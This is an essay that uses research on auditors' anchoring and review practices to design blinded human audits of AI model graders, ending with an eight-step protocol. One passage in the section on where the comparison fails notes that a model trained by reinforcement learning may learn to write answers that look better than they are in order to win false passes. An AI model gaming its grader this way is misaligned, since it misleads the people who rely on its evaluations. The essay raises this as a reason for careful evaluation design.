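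All the auditors received three years of earlier accounts and some background on the company. Thirty-one of them, chosen at random, also received the current year's unaudited accounts before forming an expectation, while the other 28 received them afterwards. Everyone then learned that the audit manager wanted the change in gross profit investigated. They read five possible causes, two innocent and three involving errors, with the result of one audit test for each, and then chose the most likely cause.

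| | Saw the client's figures first | Formed an expectation first |
|---|---|---|
| Average expectation | $19.7 million | $18.1 million |
| Ranked the right test as most relevant | 19% | 57% |
| Chose the true cause | 13% | 54% |
| Chose an innocent cause | 65% | 15% |

Both groups ended up with the same information but received it in a different order. The 41-percentage-point difference in finding the true cause is large, although with so few auditors the real effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 63 points.

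The shift in the average expectation corresponds to a λ of about 0.85, compared with 0.36 in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. Some of the shift may have been reasonable, because the early group could also see the rest of the current accounts, and AS 2305 allows auditors to use relationships between figures from the same year. An auditor who knew that sales had grown faster than usual would have had good reason to expect a higher profit.

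The blind expectations were no more accurate on average. The correct gross profit was about $19.0 million, so the blind average was $0.9 million too low, while the average from auditors who had seen the client's figure was $0.7 million too high. But the blind expectations left a large gap between the auditor's figure and the client's, which called for an explanation. The same low expectations would have left a gap of $0.9 million even if the client had reported the correct profit, so forming an expectation first can lead to some unnecessary investigations.

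Seeing the figures early also affected how auditors used the evidence. Auditors who saw them early rated the innocent causes as more likely than the errors (6.6 against 4.7 on a ten-point scale), while the other group showed no significant preference. Of the six early viewers who ranked the right test as most relevant, only two then chose the true cause, compared with 14 of the 16 in the other group. These numbers are tiny, but the difference suggests that giving an anchored auditor the right evidence may not be enough to lead them to the true cause.

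Judging first helped much more here than in the experiments on AI advice. One reason may be that Pike and colleagues asked for a cause. When they asked whether the client's profit was reasonably stated, on a scale where 10 meant that it was, the early viewers averaged 6.2. The auditors who formed an expectation first averaged 5.1, near the middle of the scale, though more than half of them had found the error. If the form had offered only "pass" and "fail", the two groups might have looked quite similar. An organiser who asks auditors why a solution fails may see an effect of order that would not show in the labels alone.

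The experiment may understate the harm of seeing the client's figure early, because the manager's request forced everyone to investigate. Without that request, an auditor who saw the figure early and expected $19.7 million might have accepted the client's $20.0 million without investigating. The researchers also supplied the error explanations, which these auditors might not have thought of themselves. On the other hand, the participants didn't know the client, and no senior colleague reviewed their work, as one normally would. They also had no time limit. Pike and colleagues suspect that under time pressure, more of the auditors without the client's figures would have behaved like those who had them.

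In the research that Pike and colleagues cite, instructions alone did not remove the influence of the client's figure, and neither accountability nor experience overcame the bias of knowing irrelevant information. This counts against Dratsch's suggestion that making people feel accountable would reduce their deference to AI. Restructuring the task looks more promising. According to Pike and colleagues, Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008) used this approach to reduce the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of ignoring something one already knows, in an experiment on how managers influence auditors' assessments of a company's internal controls.

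### Judging a test by its result

Auditors can form an expectation without the client's help and still make mistakes when they compare it with the client's figure. *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* (Glover, Prawitt and Wilks, 2004) cites a review of audit files from 2000. In a fifth of the cases where auditors relied mainly on an analytical procedure, it was too weak for the purpose.

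Glover and colleagues suspected that auditors trust a weak test more when it gives a convenient answer. Finding a significant difference means more work, and 56 of the 68 auditors they asked said an auditor would rather not find one.

In the first experiment, senior auditors estimated a client's interest income with a crude calculation from broad totals. The client's figure was wrong in every case, but for some auditors the crude estimate happened to match it. Those auditors rated the calculation as stronger evidence than the other auditors did, although the method was equally weak for both groups. Everyone then did a more detailed calculation that revealed the error. The auditors whose estimate had matched lowered their rating of the crude method to about the level the others had given it from the start.

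An auditor has some reason to trust a test more when it agrees with the client's figure. Most figures in company accounts are roughly right, so agreement is some evidence that the test works. But the auditor can't then use the test as independent support for that figure, since the figure was the reason for trusting the test.

A second experiment tested a simple remedy by having some auditors describe the weaknesses of the crude calculation before doing it. They gave it less weight than the other auditors did. The same prompt made no difference to graduate auditing students, who probably knew too little about what makes such a calculation precise.

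Someone auditing a model grader could make the same mistake. After running two quick tests on a program, the auditor may decide that two were enough if the verdict is "pass", but run a third if it is "fail". To guard against this, the auditor could record, before seeing the verdict, what they did and didn't test.

### Independent estimates of uncertain amounts

Some figures in a company's accounts are estimates, such as the amount a bank expects its borrowers will fail to repay. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2501*, the auditor can test the company's method, develop an independent expectation, look at what happened after the date of the estimate, or combine these approaches.

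Suppose a bank has set aside $4 million for bad loans. The auditor could check the bank's calculation and assumptions, make a separate estimate from default rates at similar banks, or wait a few months to see which borrowers pay. The advantage of waiting is that neither the bank's opinion nor the auditor's affects whether a borrower pays. Auditors of graders can sometimes use later events too, such as when a program that the grader passed crashes in use.

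"Independent" has a loose meaning in this standard. The auditor may use "some or all" of their own methods, data and assumptions, and may take the rest from the company after testing it. If the tests miss a flaw in a borrowed method, both estimates will contain the same mistake and will agree. The auditor must also take the company's process and main assumptions into account, so they can't form their estimate without knowing something of the company's reasoning.

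The expectation can be a range. If the auditor decides that anything from $3.5 million to $5.5 million is reasonable, the bank's $4 million passes. An auditor who already knows the bank's figure could easily stretch the range to include it. The PCAOB requires the range to contain only reasonable outcomes that the auditor can support with evidence, which limits this but leaves room for judgement. The PCAOB staff's *Audit Focus* warns that auditors may anchor on management's estimates and give too much weight to evidence that confirms them.

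A client's reputation can have a similar influence. In *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors' Scrutiny*, Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright asked 63 senior auditors to assess a hard-to-value investment with no close equivalent on the market. Its value depended on the discount rate used to convert future income into a value today. The client defended its rate by citing three other companies, one of which had little in common with the investment but used the rate most favourable to the client.

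Some auditors read that the client's estimates for earlier investments had proved accurate, and others read that they had needed large corrections. An accurate record made the auditors plan less scrutiny, which was sensible. But it also made them judge the client's comparisons more reasonable and choose a rate more favorable to the client. These auditors scored a weak comparison about as highly as a somewhat better one, while auditors who knew of past errors could tell the two apart. Ten audit partners had earlier judged the same kind of evidence, and all said that the client's record would not change their assessment of it.

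A grader's record is more informative than this client's, because a grader applies much the same process to thousands of items. But a good record doesn't make a bad reason for a particular verdict any better, and an auditor who has just read that the grader is 95% accurate may not examine its reasons closely.

The PCAOB's rules apply in the United States. Many other countries follow the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standard on estimates is ISA 540. The board intended to review how the revised version works in practice and to finish that review by the end of 2026, according to the IAASB (2026) work plan.

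### Confirmations that leave the amount blank

Auditors can also ask someone outside the company. If a client reports that a customer owes it $8,400, the auditor can write to the customer. The auditor usually states the amount and asks whether the customer agrees. In a blank confirmation, the auditor leaves the amount out and asks the customer to fill it in.

When an auditor asks a client's customer to confirm a balance, the customer can agree with a stated amount without checking its records, but has to look up the balance to fill in a blank form. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025, therefore says that blank forms may provide more reliable evidence, but that fewer people may reply because the forms take more effort. If a customer doesn't reply, the auditor has to test the balance another way, such as by looking for later payments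 or shipping documents.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an auditor writes to 100 customers and ten of the recorded balances are wrong. If the letters state the amounts, 80 customers reply, including eight whose balances are wrong, but half of those eight agree without checking. The auditor learns of four errors and has 20 balances left to test by other means. If the letters leave the amount blank, only 60 customers reply, but all six with wrong balances report a different amount. The auditor learns of six errors but has 40 balances left to test. The blank form would find fewer errors than the other form if its response rate fell below 40%.

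In a third kind of letter, the negative confirmation, the auditor asks the customer to reply only if the amount is wrong. The auditor can't tell whether a silent customer checked the balance, ignored the letter or never received it. The PCAOB does not accept negative confirmations alone as sufficient evidence.

Forms for auditing a grader can have the same three designs. A form with an empty label box resembles the blank confirmation. A form that displays "pass" and asks "Do you agree?" resembles the letter with a stated amount. The riskiest form displays "pass" and records agreement unless the auditor clicks a button to object, so an auditor who skips an item will appear to have confirmed it.

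### What the standards leave open

Auditors often know the client's figure before they form an expectation, and Pike and colleagues cite a survey which found that auditors typically have access to it. When planning an audit, auditors also compare figures across the whole accounts to decide where errors are most likely, and they may later have to form supposedly independent expectations for some of the same figures. Pike and colleagues consider it impractical to make auditors form their expectations before seeing any of the current year's accounts.

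AS 2305 also doesn't require auditors to form their expectation before seeing the client's figure. Their assurance is supposed to come from data "derived from other sources", and when the procedure is the main test of an important figure, they have to document the expectation and the factors behind it. But the standard doesn't require them to record whether they had already seen the client's figure, so a file can look complete even if the auditor worked backwards from that figure.

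The PCAOB's June 2024 proposal, described in *Substantive Analytical Procedures*, would have tightened the standard by stopping auditors from developing an expectation from the company's amount or from information based on it. In its *Comment Letter* (2024), the Center for Audit Quality supported modernising the standard but asked for a clearer definition of "company's amount", to distinguish it from other figures the company prepares. The distinction matters because auditors could hardly form expectations without using some of the company's own records.

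The proposal has not become a rule. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026), the PCAOB's new leaders dropped almost all of its unfinished rule-writing projects in May 2026. The November agenda in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* does not include the proposal. The proposal would have addressed using the client's figure in the calculation, but an auditor who had merely seen the figure and then chose a 5% rent increase because it seemed about right would have been hard to catch.

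In August 2026, the IAASB (2026) proposed a revised version of ISA 520, its standard on analytical procedures. The Australian standards board summarises the changes in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (AUASB, 2026). Auditors would need an expectation precise enough to detect a misstatement and would have to investigate any difference above a set threshold. That threshold could not exceed performance materiality, a limit that auditors set low enough to stop small errors from adding up to a serious one. None of the changes in the summary would require auditors to form the expectation before seeing the client's figure.

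### Where the comparison with model graders fails

A client's managers may want profits to look high, and they can choose which evidence and explanations to give the auditor. They may also be able to alter several records so that the figures agree, which is why AS 2305 warns that analytical procedures alone are poorly suited to detecting fraud. Several audit rules exist because of this conflict of interest. For example, auditors must send confirmation letters directly to customers and receive the replies directly, so that nobody at the company can change them.

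A grader usually gains nothing from having its verdict confirmed, but in reinforcement learning the model under training is rewarded for a false pass and may learn to write answers that look better than they are. In this respect, the model's answer is more like the client's accounts than the grader's verdict is. Hiding the verdict doesn't protect the auditor from a persuasive answer, because the auditor has to read the answer to judge it.

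The property company's auditor had independent evidence in a letting agent's records and last year's rents, which the client's error had not affected. Someone who audits a grader without seeing its verdict usually has only the answer the grader read, unless they run new tests or look up a claim in a source the grader did not use.

An organiser could use the financial auditor's method for a whole batch. Suppose blind audits of earlier batches suggest that about 73% of solutions should be sound, and the organiser decides in advance to accept a difference of four percentage points. In the batch of 500, the grader passes 80%, seven points above the expected figure, so the organiser investigates. If the explanation offered is that the model has improved, the organiser would have to check it, just as an auditor would have to check the manager's claim that rents went up.

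However, the pass rate reflects only the difference between the two kinds of error. The grader's 40 false passes and five false fails raise it by seven points. With 40 of each, the grader would pass exactly the expected 73% of the batch but get 80 solutions wrong. AS 2305 warns that errors can cancel out in this way, and notes that monthly figures generally work better than annual ones. The organiser could similarly compare the grader's pass rates for each type of task, but would still need people to judge individual items.

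The organiser can hide an automated verdict more easily than a financial auditor can avoid seeing the client's figures. Financial auditors have to understand the client's business, and will probably come across its figures along the way. An auditor can judge a program or a proof without knowing the verdict, so the software can leave it off the screen.

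## How financial auditors review each other's work

After a financial auditor compares the figure they expected with the client's, a colleague checks the work. This review is unblinded because the file already contains the auditor's conclusion. Experiments show that earlier conclusions can influence later judgements, but accounting firms also have good reasons for leaving them in view.

### From preparer to quality reviewer

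The auditor who carries out a test, known as the preparer, records its purpose, steps, results and conclusion in a working paper. A more senior member of the team then reviews the paper. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the reviewer evaluates whether the preparer did the work and documented it, whether the test achieved its purpose, and whether the results support the conclusion. The partner in charge must read enough of the file to judge the most important decisions, and remains responsible for the audit even if others help supervise it.

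Someone outside the team, called the engagement quality reviewer, then examines the audit. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, the reviewer is usually another partner in the firm but can come from elsewhere. They evaluate the team's most significant judgements, such as how large an error must be to matter and where fraud is a serious risk. The firm can't let the client use the audit report until the reviewer approves it.

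The standard requires the quality reviewer to be independent of the client. The reviewer should not make decisions for the team and, with some exemptions, cannot have led either of the two previous audits. These rules exclude people with a stake in the client or in the team's work, but the reviewer still sees the team's conclusions. The reviewer talks to the partner, reads the documents, and evaluates whether they support those conclusions.

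The quality reviewer may approve the report only if, after a careful review, they are not aware of a significant deficiency. Approval therefore doesn't mean that they reached the same conclusion from the evidence themselves.

Amendments to AS 1220 that take effect on December 15, 2026, leave this process unchanged. They accompany QC 1000, a new standard on how firms control the quality of their work. Prickett (2026) reports in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation comes into force* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved changes to QC 1000 in November without moving its start date.

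### Reading the file or repeating the test

A reviewer can read a working paper or reperform the test, which means repeating it from the original evidence. The property company reported rental income of $2,190,000, which included deposits it would have to return. If the preparer saw that figure first and then assumed that all rents had risen by 5%, the difference between expected and reported income would fall within the tolerance. The preparer would then conclude in the working paper that the income is reasonable.

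The arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer who only read the paper could easily approve it. A reviewer who repeated the test from the leases would find that only 40 tenants paid more than last year, and would investigate the unexplained $90,000. But reperformance isn't necessarily blind, and someone who repeated the test knowing the first result might also settle on 5%.

Quality review consists mostly of reading and discussion. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, does not require the quality reviewer to obtain evidence. Having outsiders redo the work is more of a special measure. *Revisions to the Code Addressing the Objectivity of an Engagement Quality Reviewer*, which amends an ethics code for accountants, suggests it might help to have another firm redo part of an engagement when an auditor has a financial interest or is too close to the client.

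Reading a workpaper is a poor way to find what its preparer left out. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, write that PCAOB inspectors might have to redo most of a team's assessment of a client's risks to discover that the team had overlooked a fact about that client, and that they don't have time to do this.

*Engagement Quality Review*, a study by PCAOB staff, uses inspection and enforcement records, outside data and public comments to provide descriptive evidence on how quality review has changed in practice. But reviewers under AS 1220 see the audit team's conclusions, so records of their reviews can't show what they would have found without seeing those conclusions.

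### Last year's ratings in this year's form

Auditors rate a client's risks every year and do more testing where the risks are high. Some firms copy last year's ratings and evidence into this year's form, which makes them the default: they stand unless someone changes them. In *Prepopulating Audit Workpapers with Prior Year Assessments* (Bonner, Majors and Ritter, 2018), 22% of the auditors studied had used only prefilled forms, 28% only blank ones, and the rest both.

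In that experiment, auditors with prefilled forms were less accurate about risks that had changed. They tended to keep last year's ratings, and they worked faster. The effect was smaller but still present among auditors who seemed to care more about accuracy.

Bonner and Majors repeated the experiment with 111 junior auditors with an average of 14 months' experience. The auditors read about a client's current situation and rated 19 risks from 1 to 5. Since the previous year, eight risks had risen, six had fallen and five had stayed the same. About half the auditors received a prefilled form and the others a blank one. Everyone could open last year's form in a separate file, so both groups had the same information.

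The experiment also tested a remedy by giving about half of each group guidance that their firm wanted them to get the direction of any change right and not worry about the exact number. The guidance explained that raising a rating when a risk has risen helps the team catch errors, and lowering one when a risk has fallen avoids unnecessary work.

| Form | Changed risks rated correctly (of 14) | Unchanged risks rated correctly (of 5) |
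|---|---|---|
| Prefilled | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Blank | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Prefilled, with guidance | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank, with guidance | 10.11 | 3.89 |

Without the guidance, auditors got 53% of the changed risks right with a prefilled form and 70% with a blank one, a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. On unchanged risks, they did better with the prefilled form, getting 91% right compared with 63% on the blank one.

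Prefilled forms would produce more correct ratings overall if more than about 38% of a client's risks had stayed the same, according to the break-even formula for displayed verdicts. The figure is rough because the researchers accepted any change in the right direction for a changed risk but required exactly last year's rating for an unchanged one. Many clients' risks probably change little from year to year, so a firm that only counted correct ratings might prefer prefilled forms, even though a major reason for rating the risks again is to find the ones that have changed. An organiser who shows auditors a grader's verdicts faces the same trade-off.

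Bonner and Majors suggest three reasons why people keep a default. A rating that is already in the form looks like one the firm would accept in case of doubt. People also expect to regret a mistake more if they made it by changing something than by leaving it alone. Keeping a rating also takes less effort. An auditor can justify last year's 3 with a few facts, but changing it means weighing all the evidence and then choosing between a 4 and a 5.

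The guidance addressed all three reasons, but the experiment only partly supports two of them. The guidance seemed to help most among auditors who thought it acceptable to keep last year's rating when unsure, and among those who cared less about accuracy. These patterns fit the explanations about the firm's approval and effort. The guidance's effect did not vary with auditors' answers to questions about regret, perhaps because those questions also measured worries about missing errors and going over budget.

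Bonner and Majors conclude that the guidance removed the harm from prefilled forms, which is a little too strong. The guidance clearly helped auditors who used those forms, but the evidence that it narrowed the gap between the two forms was only marginal (one-tailed *p* = 0.063), and a gap of 0.85 risks remained. That gap was not statistically significant, but with about 28 auditors in each group, it could still be real.

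The guidance still worked better than two reminders in the 2018 experiment, which told auditors to be sceptical and not to rely only on what they knew from earlier audits. Neither reminder reduced the effect of the prefilled form. An organiser who wants auditors to look for a grader's false passes should probably tell them so and explain why, not just ask them to be careful.

Last year's rating concerns last year's facts, so it is not quite like a grader's verdict. A closer parallel would be an organiser copying the previous round's labels into the form for an audit of a new model version. Leaving the label box blank may not stop auditors from following the verdict if it appears beside the box. Schroeder's workers followed GPT-4's labels about as much when the labels appeared as text as when the form had them already highlighted. Bonner and Majors's auditors, by contrast, had to open another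 file to see the old ratings.

### A preparer's feelings about the client

Reviewers may know things about a preparer that should make them more cautious. Michele Frank and Vicky Hoffman (2015) tested whether reviewers use such information well. The American Accounting Association's *Audit reviews aren't as effective as generally thought* describes their experiment. The participants were 119 audit managers from two of the four largest accounting firms, and they averaged more than nine years' experience.

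The managers reviewed a colleague's work on a maker of electronic components. The company's unsold stock might have lost value because a competitor had developed a product that might be better and would sell for about 20% less. Half of the managers saw a version in which the preparer had concluded that the company didn't need to reduce the stock's value in its accounts, and the other half saw one in which the preparer had recommended a $1.2 million reduction, or write-down.

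Some managers also learned how the preparer felt about the client's controller, who runs its accounting. The two had worked together at a different company. The preparer had really liked the controller in the version with no write-down, and had found him arrogant and extremely unpleasant in the other. The table shows the average write-down that the managers themselves recommended.

| Preparer's conclusion | Managers who knew nothing of the preparer's feelings | Managers who knew |
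|---|---|---|
| No write-down | $119,200 | $42,000 |
| $1.2 million write-down | $183,103 | $357,333 |

Managers who knew about the feelings followed the preparer's conclusion more closely than managers who didn't, though they should have trusted it less. Changing the preparer's conclusion by $1.2 million changed the average recommendation by about $64,000 among managers who didn't know (an anchoring weight λ of 0.05) and by about $315,000 among those who did (a λ of 0.26).

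The managers were probably aware of the danger. In a separate group of 40 experienced auditors, 38 said a preparer's feelings might lead to a judgement more or less favourable than the evidence warranted, and 27 put the chance at 50% or more.

Frank and Hoffman explain the result as ironic rebound. When people try to ignore something, part of their mind keeps checking whether it is influencing them, which keeps them thinking about it. They check more if they don't know how much to discount it. For the same reason, jurors told to disregard evidence can end up giving it more attention.

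Another possibility is that the managers came to share the preparer's liking or dislike of the controller. They may also have treated the preparer's opinion as evidence of how far to trust the controller's accounts. The researchers tried to prevent this by setting the earlier relationship at another company and saying the client's staff were competent, but a warning that someone is unpleasant could still make a reviewer suspicious.

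The size of the effect is also uncertain. With about 30 managers in each group, one manager who recommended the full $1.2 million would raise the group's average by about $40,000. Two such managers would account for the whole difference in the first row of the table.

The managers who knew nothing about the preparer's feelings could all see the preparer's conclusion, but it had no statistically significant influence on them. This is one of the more favorable results for unblinded review. Experienced people who can see the evidence may sometimes give a displayed conclusion little weight, at least when they can choose any amount and have no default to accept.

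The experiment raises the possibility that a warning could backfire in audits of graders. If an organiser displayed a verdict with a note that the grader tends to favour long answers, auditors who tried to allow for this might follow the verdict more. Vicente and Matute's warnings about AI errors did not have that effect, but they did not describe the reasons behind a particular judgement, and such reasons may be harder to set aside.

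### Doing the work before reviewing it

Doing similar work first might help reviewers who find it hard to judge work they have only read about. Heather Carrasco (2016) tested this in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development* with 67 accounting master's students, who had an average of about eight weeks' audit experience. Some first carried out tests on a fictional company's investments, while the others reviewed the same tests that someone else had done.

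Everyone then reviewed a second company's papers, which contained eight planted errors. Five were mechanical, such as a missing sign-off or an adjustment with its debit and credit reversed. Three were conceptual, including a step the preparer had signed off without checking an investment's year-end value.

Carrasco also varied whether the students worked alone or in a room with a woman playing an audit manager. The students knew she would not review their work. The idea was that people make more effort in front of someone senior, and that effort helps most on a familiar task.

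| First task and setting | All errors found (of 8) | Mechanical errors found (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Did tests, alone | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Reviewed tests, alone | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Did tests, manager present | 1.57 | 1.14 |
| Reviewed tests, manager present | 1.06 | 0.38 |

Carrasco concludes that doing the tests first improved the later review, but the evidence is weak. Across both settings, students who had done tests found 1.06 errors on average and those who hadn't found 0.94, a difference that could easily be chance. The benefit was clearer for mechanical errors (0.64 against 0.35), but it came entirely from the students who had the manager in the room. Doing the tests first did not help with conceptual errors, which are closer to the mistakes a capable grader would make.

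The students who did tests first also did them for a different company, so the experiment did not compare reading with reperformance. But the students overlooked about seven of the eight errors, which shows how much inexperienced reviewers can miss. More senior people would not necessarily catch them all. Carrasco cites earlier research in which junior staff found more mechanical errors than audit seniors, and seniors found more than managers.

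### Why firms leave the conclusion in view

The most obvious reason to read a working paper rather than redo it is that reading takes less time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a paper takes one hour to read and ten hours to redo, and that four out of 20 papers contain an error. Reading catches 30% of the errors, and redoing the work catches 80%. In 20 hours, a reviewer could read all 20 papers and expect to find 1.2 errors, or redo two papers and expect to find 0.3. A firm that wants to correct as many errors as possible should have the reviewer read.

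A firm that relied on reading alone would underestimate how often its preparers make mistakes, because the reviewer would report errors in 6% of the papers when the true rate is 20%. Two redone papers would be too few to estimate the rate reliably, so the firm would have to pay to have many more redone.

Hiding a grader's verdict adds much less work, because an auditor has to read the program or proof and look for flaws whether or not the verdict is shown. The main extra work in blind review is settling more disagreements.

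Reviewers need to judge the reasoning as well as the result. In the property company's file, an alert reader could go straight to the weak point by asking what supports the 5% rise in rents. Someone who repeated the test without seeing the paper would know only that the two results differed. A preparer can also reach the right figure by a bad method, which may fail next year. Similarly, a grader that correctly passes a program because its comments are tidy will probably also pass a flawed program with tidy comments, and an auditor who sees only the program can't discover this faulty reasoning.

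Accountability is another reason to show reviewers the preparer's conclusion. Carrasco cites an experiment in which audit seniors made better judgements, though they took longer, when they expected to discuss their work face to face with a reviewer. Such a discussion is impossible if the reviewer never learns what the preparer concluded. This effect would not apply to a model grader, but its human auditors might be more careful if they knew a colleague would question some of their labels.

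These are good reasons for reviewers to see the conclusion at some point, but only cost is a strong reason to show it at the start. A reviewer can first form a view from the evidence and write it down, then examine the preparer's reasoning and discuss it.

The experiments don't show how much accuracy firms would gain this way, because none of them compared reviewers who could see a colleague's conclusion with reviewers who couldn't. The gain might be small for experienced managers like those who ignored the preparer's conclusion in Frank and Hoffman's experiment. It is probably larger where reviewers can agree by doing nothing, as with the prefilled forms. Since repeating every test would be too expensive, a firm could reserve this order for the few judgements that matter most. The property company's reviewer could spend ten minutes estimating the rental income from the leases before opening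 the working paper, then compare their figure with the preparer's 5%.

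## Setting up an audit that controls what the auditor sees

Researchers who check a model grader against human auditors often hide its verdicts from the auditors, at least for their main comparison. Their audits differ more in how they choose the items and how many people judge each one.

### How researchers check graders now

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on long data analyses, and a model grader marks each answer correct or incorrect. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, used a grader to check whether chatbots' claims about a user had any basis in what the user had revealed. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), a grader compared short answers with a reference answer. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, had GPT-4o score chatbots on tone, empathy, ethical guidance and engagement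 in emotionally difficult conversations.

| | Hidden from the human raters | Items and raters | Choice of items | Match with the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LongDS-Bench* | Verdict and reasoning | 450 answers, one rater each | Half passes, half fails | 93% agreement |
| Sun and colleagues | Verdict, reasoning and model's name | 400 claims, one rater | 100 from each of the grader's four categories | 90% agreement |
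| *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* | Verdict | 400 answers, two raters each | Half passes, half fails | Kappa of 0.97 and 0.93 |
| Deng and colleagues | Model's name and settings, where applicable | 70 dialogues, three raters each | Spread across chatbots and simulated users | Correlations of 0.34 to 0.65 |

"Blinded" can mean different things. Hiding a chatbot's name stops raters from favouring a famous model, but they can still copy the grader's score if they can see it. A paper should therefore list exactly what its raters could not see.

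If only one rater checks each item, nobody can tell the rater's mistakes from the grader's. The two raters who checked short answers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.95, and the grader agreed with each of them about as well.

An organiser who samples equal numbers of passes and fails gets enough of both to study, but then has to weight the results by how common each verdict is in the full batch. In the batch of 500 solutions, the blind auditor upholds 87.5% of the passes and 76% of the fails. A half-and-half sample would show about 82% agreement, but the figure for the whole batch is 85% because passes are four times as common as fails.

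Weighting matters more in the study by Sun and colleagues. Their grader labeled 41.6% of the chatbots' claims as unsupported, meaning stereotypes or inventions. The human rater found 14 unsupported claims among the 100 that the grader had labeled reasonable inferences, but only six supported claims among the 100 it had labeled stereotypes. Reasonable inferences were also about three times as common as stereotypes in the full data. Weighting the rater's labels to match the full data gives an unsupported share of about 45.5%. The grader therefore probably undercounted unsupported claims, although it agreed with the rater 95% of the time on whether a claim was supported.

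The direction of the disagreements is therefore worth reporting. In the *LongDS-Bench* audit, the grader passed 22 answers that people judged wrong and failed nine that they judged right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a grader checked whether answers agreed inappropriately with the user. Raters who could not see its labels disagreed with it on 24 of 299 examples, and the grader was stricter in all 24. It found inappropriate agreement in 52% of the examples, compared with 44% for the human majority.

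Some papers add a second check in which auditors see the verdict. For *LongDS-Bench*, an AI agent also sorted 3,207 wrong answers by type of error. People who labelled 200 of these without seeing the agent's label agreed with it 81.5% of the time. For another 200, people saw the label and its supporting evidence, and accepted it 89% of the time. Anchoring would produce a gap like this, but the researchers did not assign the cases at random. They deliberately included borderline cases in the second sample, which should have lowered agreement, so the gap may understate the effect. But some of the evidence may have persuaded people for good reasons.

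The question auditors are asked also matters. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people who had graded business students wrote their own rubrics and scored the answers before seeing the automated scores. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with the automated ones, yet they then rated 96% of the automated scores as acceptable or mainly acceptable. Someone who gave an answer 6 out of 10 may find an 8 acceptable, so a high acceptance rate doesn't mean people would have given similar scores themselves.

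### How a hidden verdict leaks

Auditors can sometimes infer a hidden verdict from how the items were chosen. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared several grader set-ups with human labels on 65 transcripts, all of them already flagged as cases where a model seemed to suspect it was being tested. Anyone who knows how these transcripts were chosen also knows that each one was flagged. Such a sample can help to choose between set-ups, but it can't show how many cases the flagging missed.

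File order can reveal verdicts too. If the software lists all the fails before the passes, an auditor will soon notice the run of bad solutions, for example after seeing 20 in a row. Sun and colleagues shuffled their claims to prevent this. A file name like "rejected_0412" also reveals the verdict, as does a form with the question "What is wrong with this solution?" instead of "Is this solution correct?"

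Feedback is harder to control because it can reveal the grader's verdicts indirectly. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in conversations, people labelled answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, then reviewed only the cases where they had disagreed with it, this time with its label and reasoning shown. Agreement between the human majority and the grader rose from 0.79 to 0.97, but the paper warns that the second figure is not an independent measure. Hiding the label in the second round would not have helped much, because if there are only two possible labels, asking people to reconsider their disagreements tells them what the grader decided. Regular reports of an auditor's agreement rate could also teach the auditor to imitate the grader.

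Adjudicators face the same problem if they receive only disputed items. *Beyond Belief* (2026), which measured how easily misinformation sways language models, gave its adjudicator a sheet of 20 replies that did not show which were disputed. A human rater had disagreed with an automated grader on ten of them, and two human raters had agreed on the other ten.

An organiser can test for leaks by asking auditors, after they have judged some items, to guess the hidden verdict on each. Auditors will often guess right even without a leak, because they and the grader are both responding to the quality of the work. In the batch, an auditor who always guessed that the grader agreed with them would be right 85% of the time. If auditors guess right clearly more often than that, the organiser should look for a leak.

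### The protocol

1. Decide in advance what the audit will estimate and which answers will count. For *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), the researcher chose 120 outputs for human labelling and fixed the instructions before running the graders, so no verdict could influence the choice. The plan barred the author and any AI model from doing the labelling. It also set a minimum kappa of 0.60 for describing the grader as checked against a person, although nobody had yet collected the labels. The drawback of choosing so early is that the organiser can't balance passes and fails.

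2. If the verdicts already exist, draw items at random from the passes and from the fails, and record each item's chance of selection. A sample of 50 passes and 50 fails from the batch would give each pass a one-in-eight chance and each fail a one-in-two chance. About 52% of the sample would be flawed, compared with 27% of the batch, which might lead auditors to report flaws too readily. A mix closer to the real one avoids this but includes fewer fails.

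3. Remove the verdict, the score, the grader's reasoning and the name of the model that wrote the answer. Give the files neutral names and shuffle them. Auditors should receive the same instructions and source material as the grader, or differences in information will look like errors. Sun and colleagues aimed for this, but their grader also saw the user's full profile, which it was told to use only for a separate check.

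4. Train the auditors on practice items, then measure their hit and false-alarm rates on other items whose correct labels are known. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), annotators discussed a shared practice round, and the researchers left those labels out of the results.

5. Have the auditor judge each item, give a reason and a confidence rating, and lock the answer, which preserves a judgement made without the verdict.

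6. When the auditor has locked every answer, reveal the verdicts on a random half of the items. Ask for a second look at the other half too, without the verdict. People sometimes change their minds just because they look again, and the second group shows how often. *DyMT-ESB* had no such group, so its figures can't separate the effect of the verdict from that of a second look.

7. Send disagreements to an adjudicator, mixed with some items on which the auditor and the grader agreed. The adjudicator should judge each item before reading either opinion.

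8. Store every answer as a new entry with a time stamp, and never overwrite an earlier one. Each entry should include the auditor, the item's place in the order, the version of the grader, and what was on the screen. The time stamps let someone else confirm that the first answer came before the reveal. The order helps to detect other habits, such as a preference for whichever of two texts comes first, which is why *A Judge Should Know What Changed* records it.

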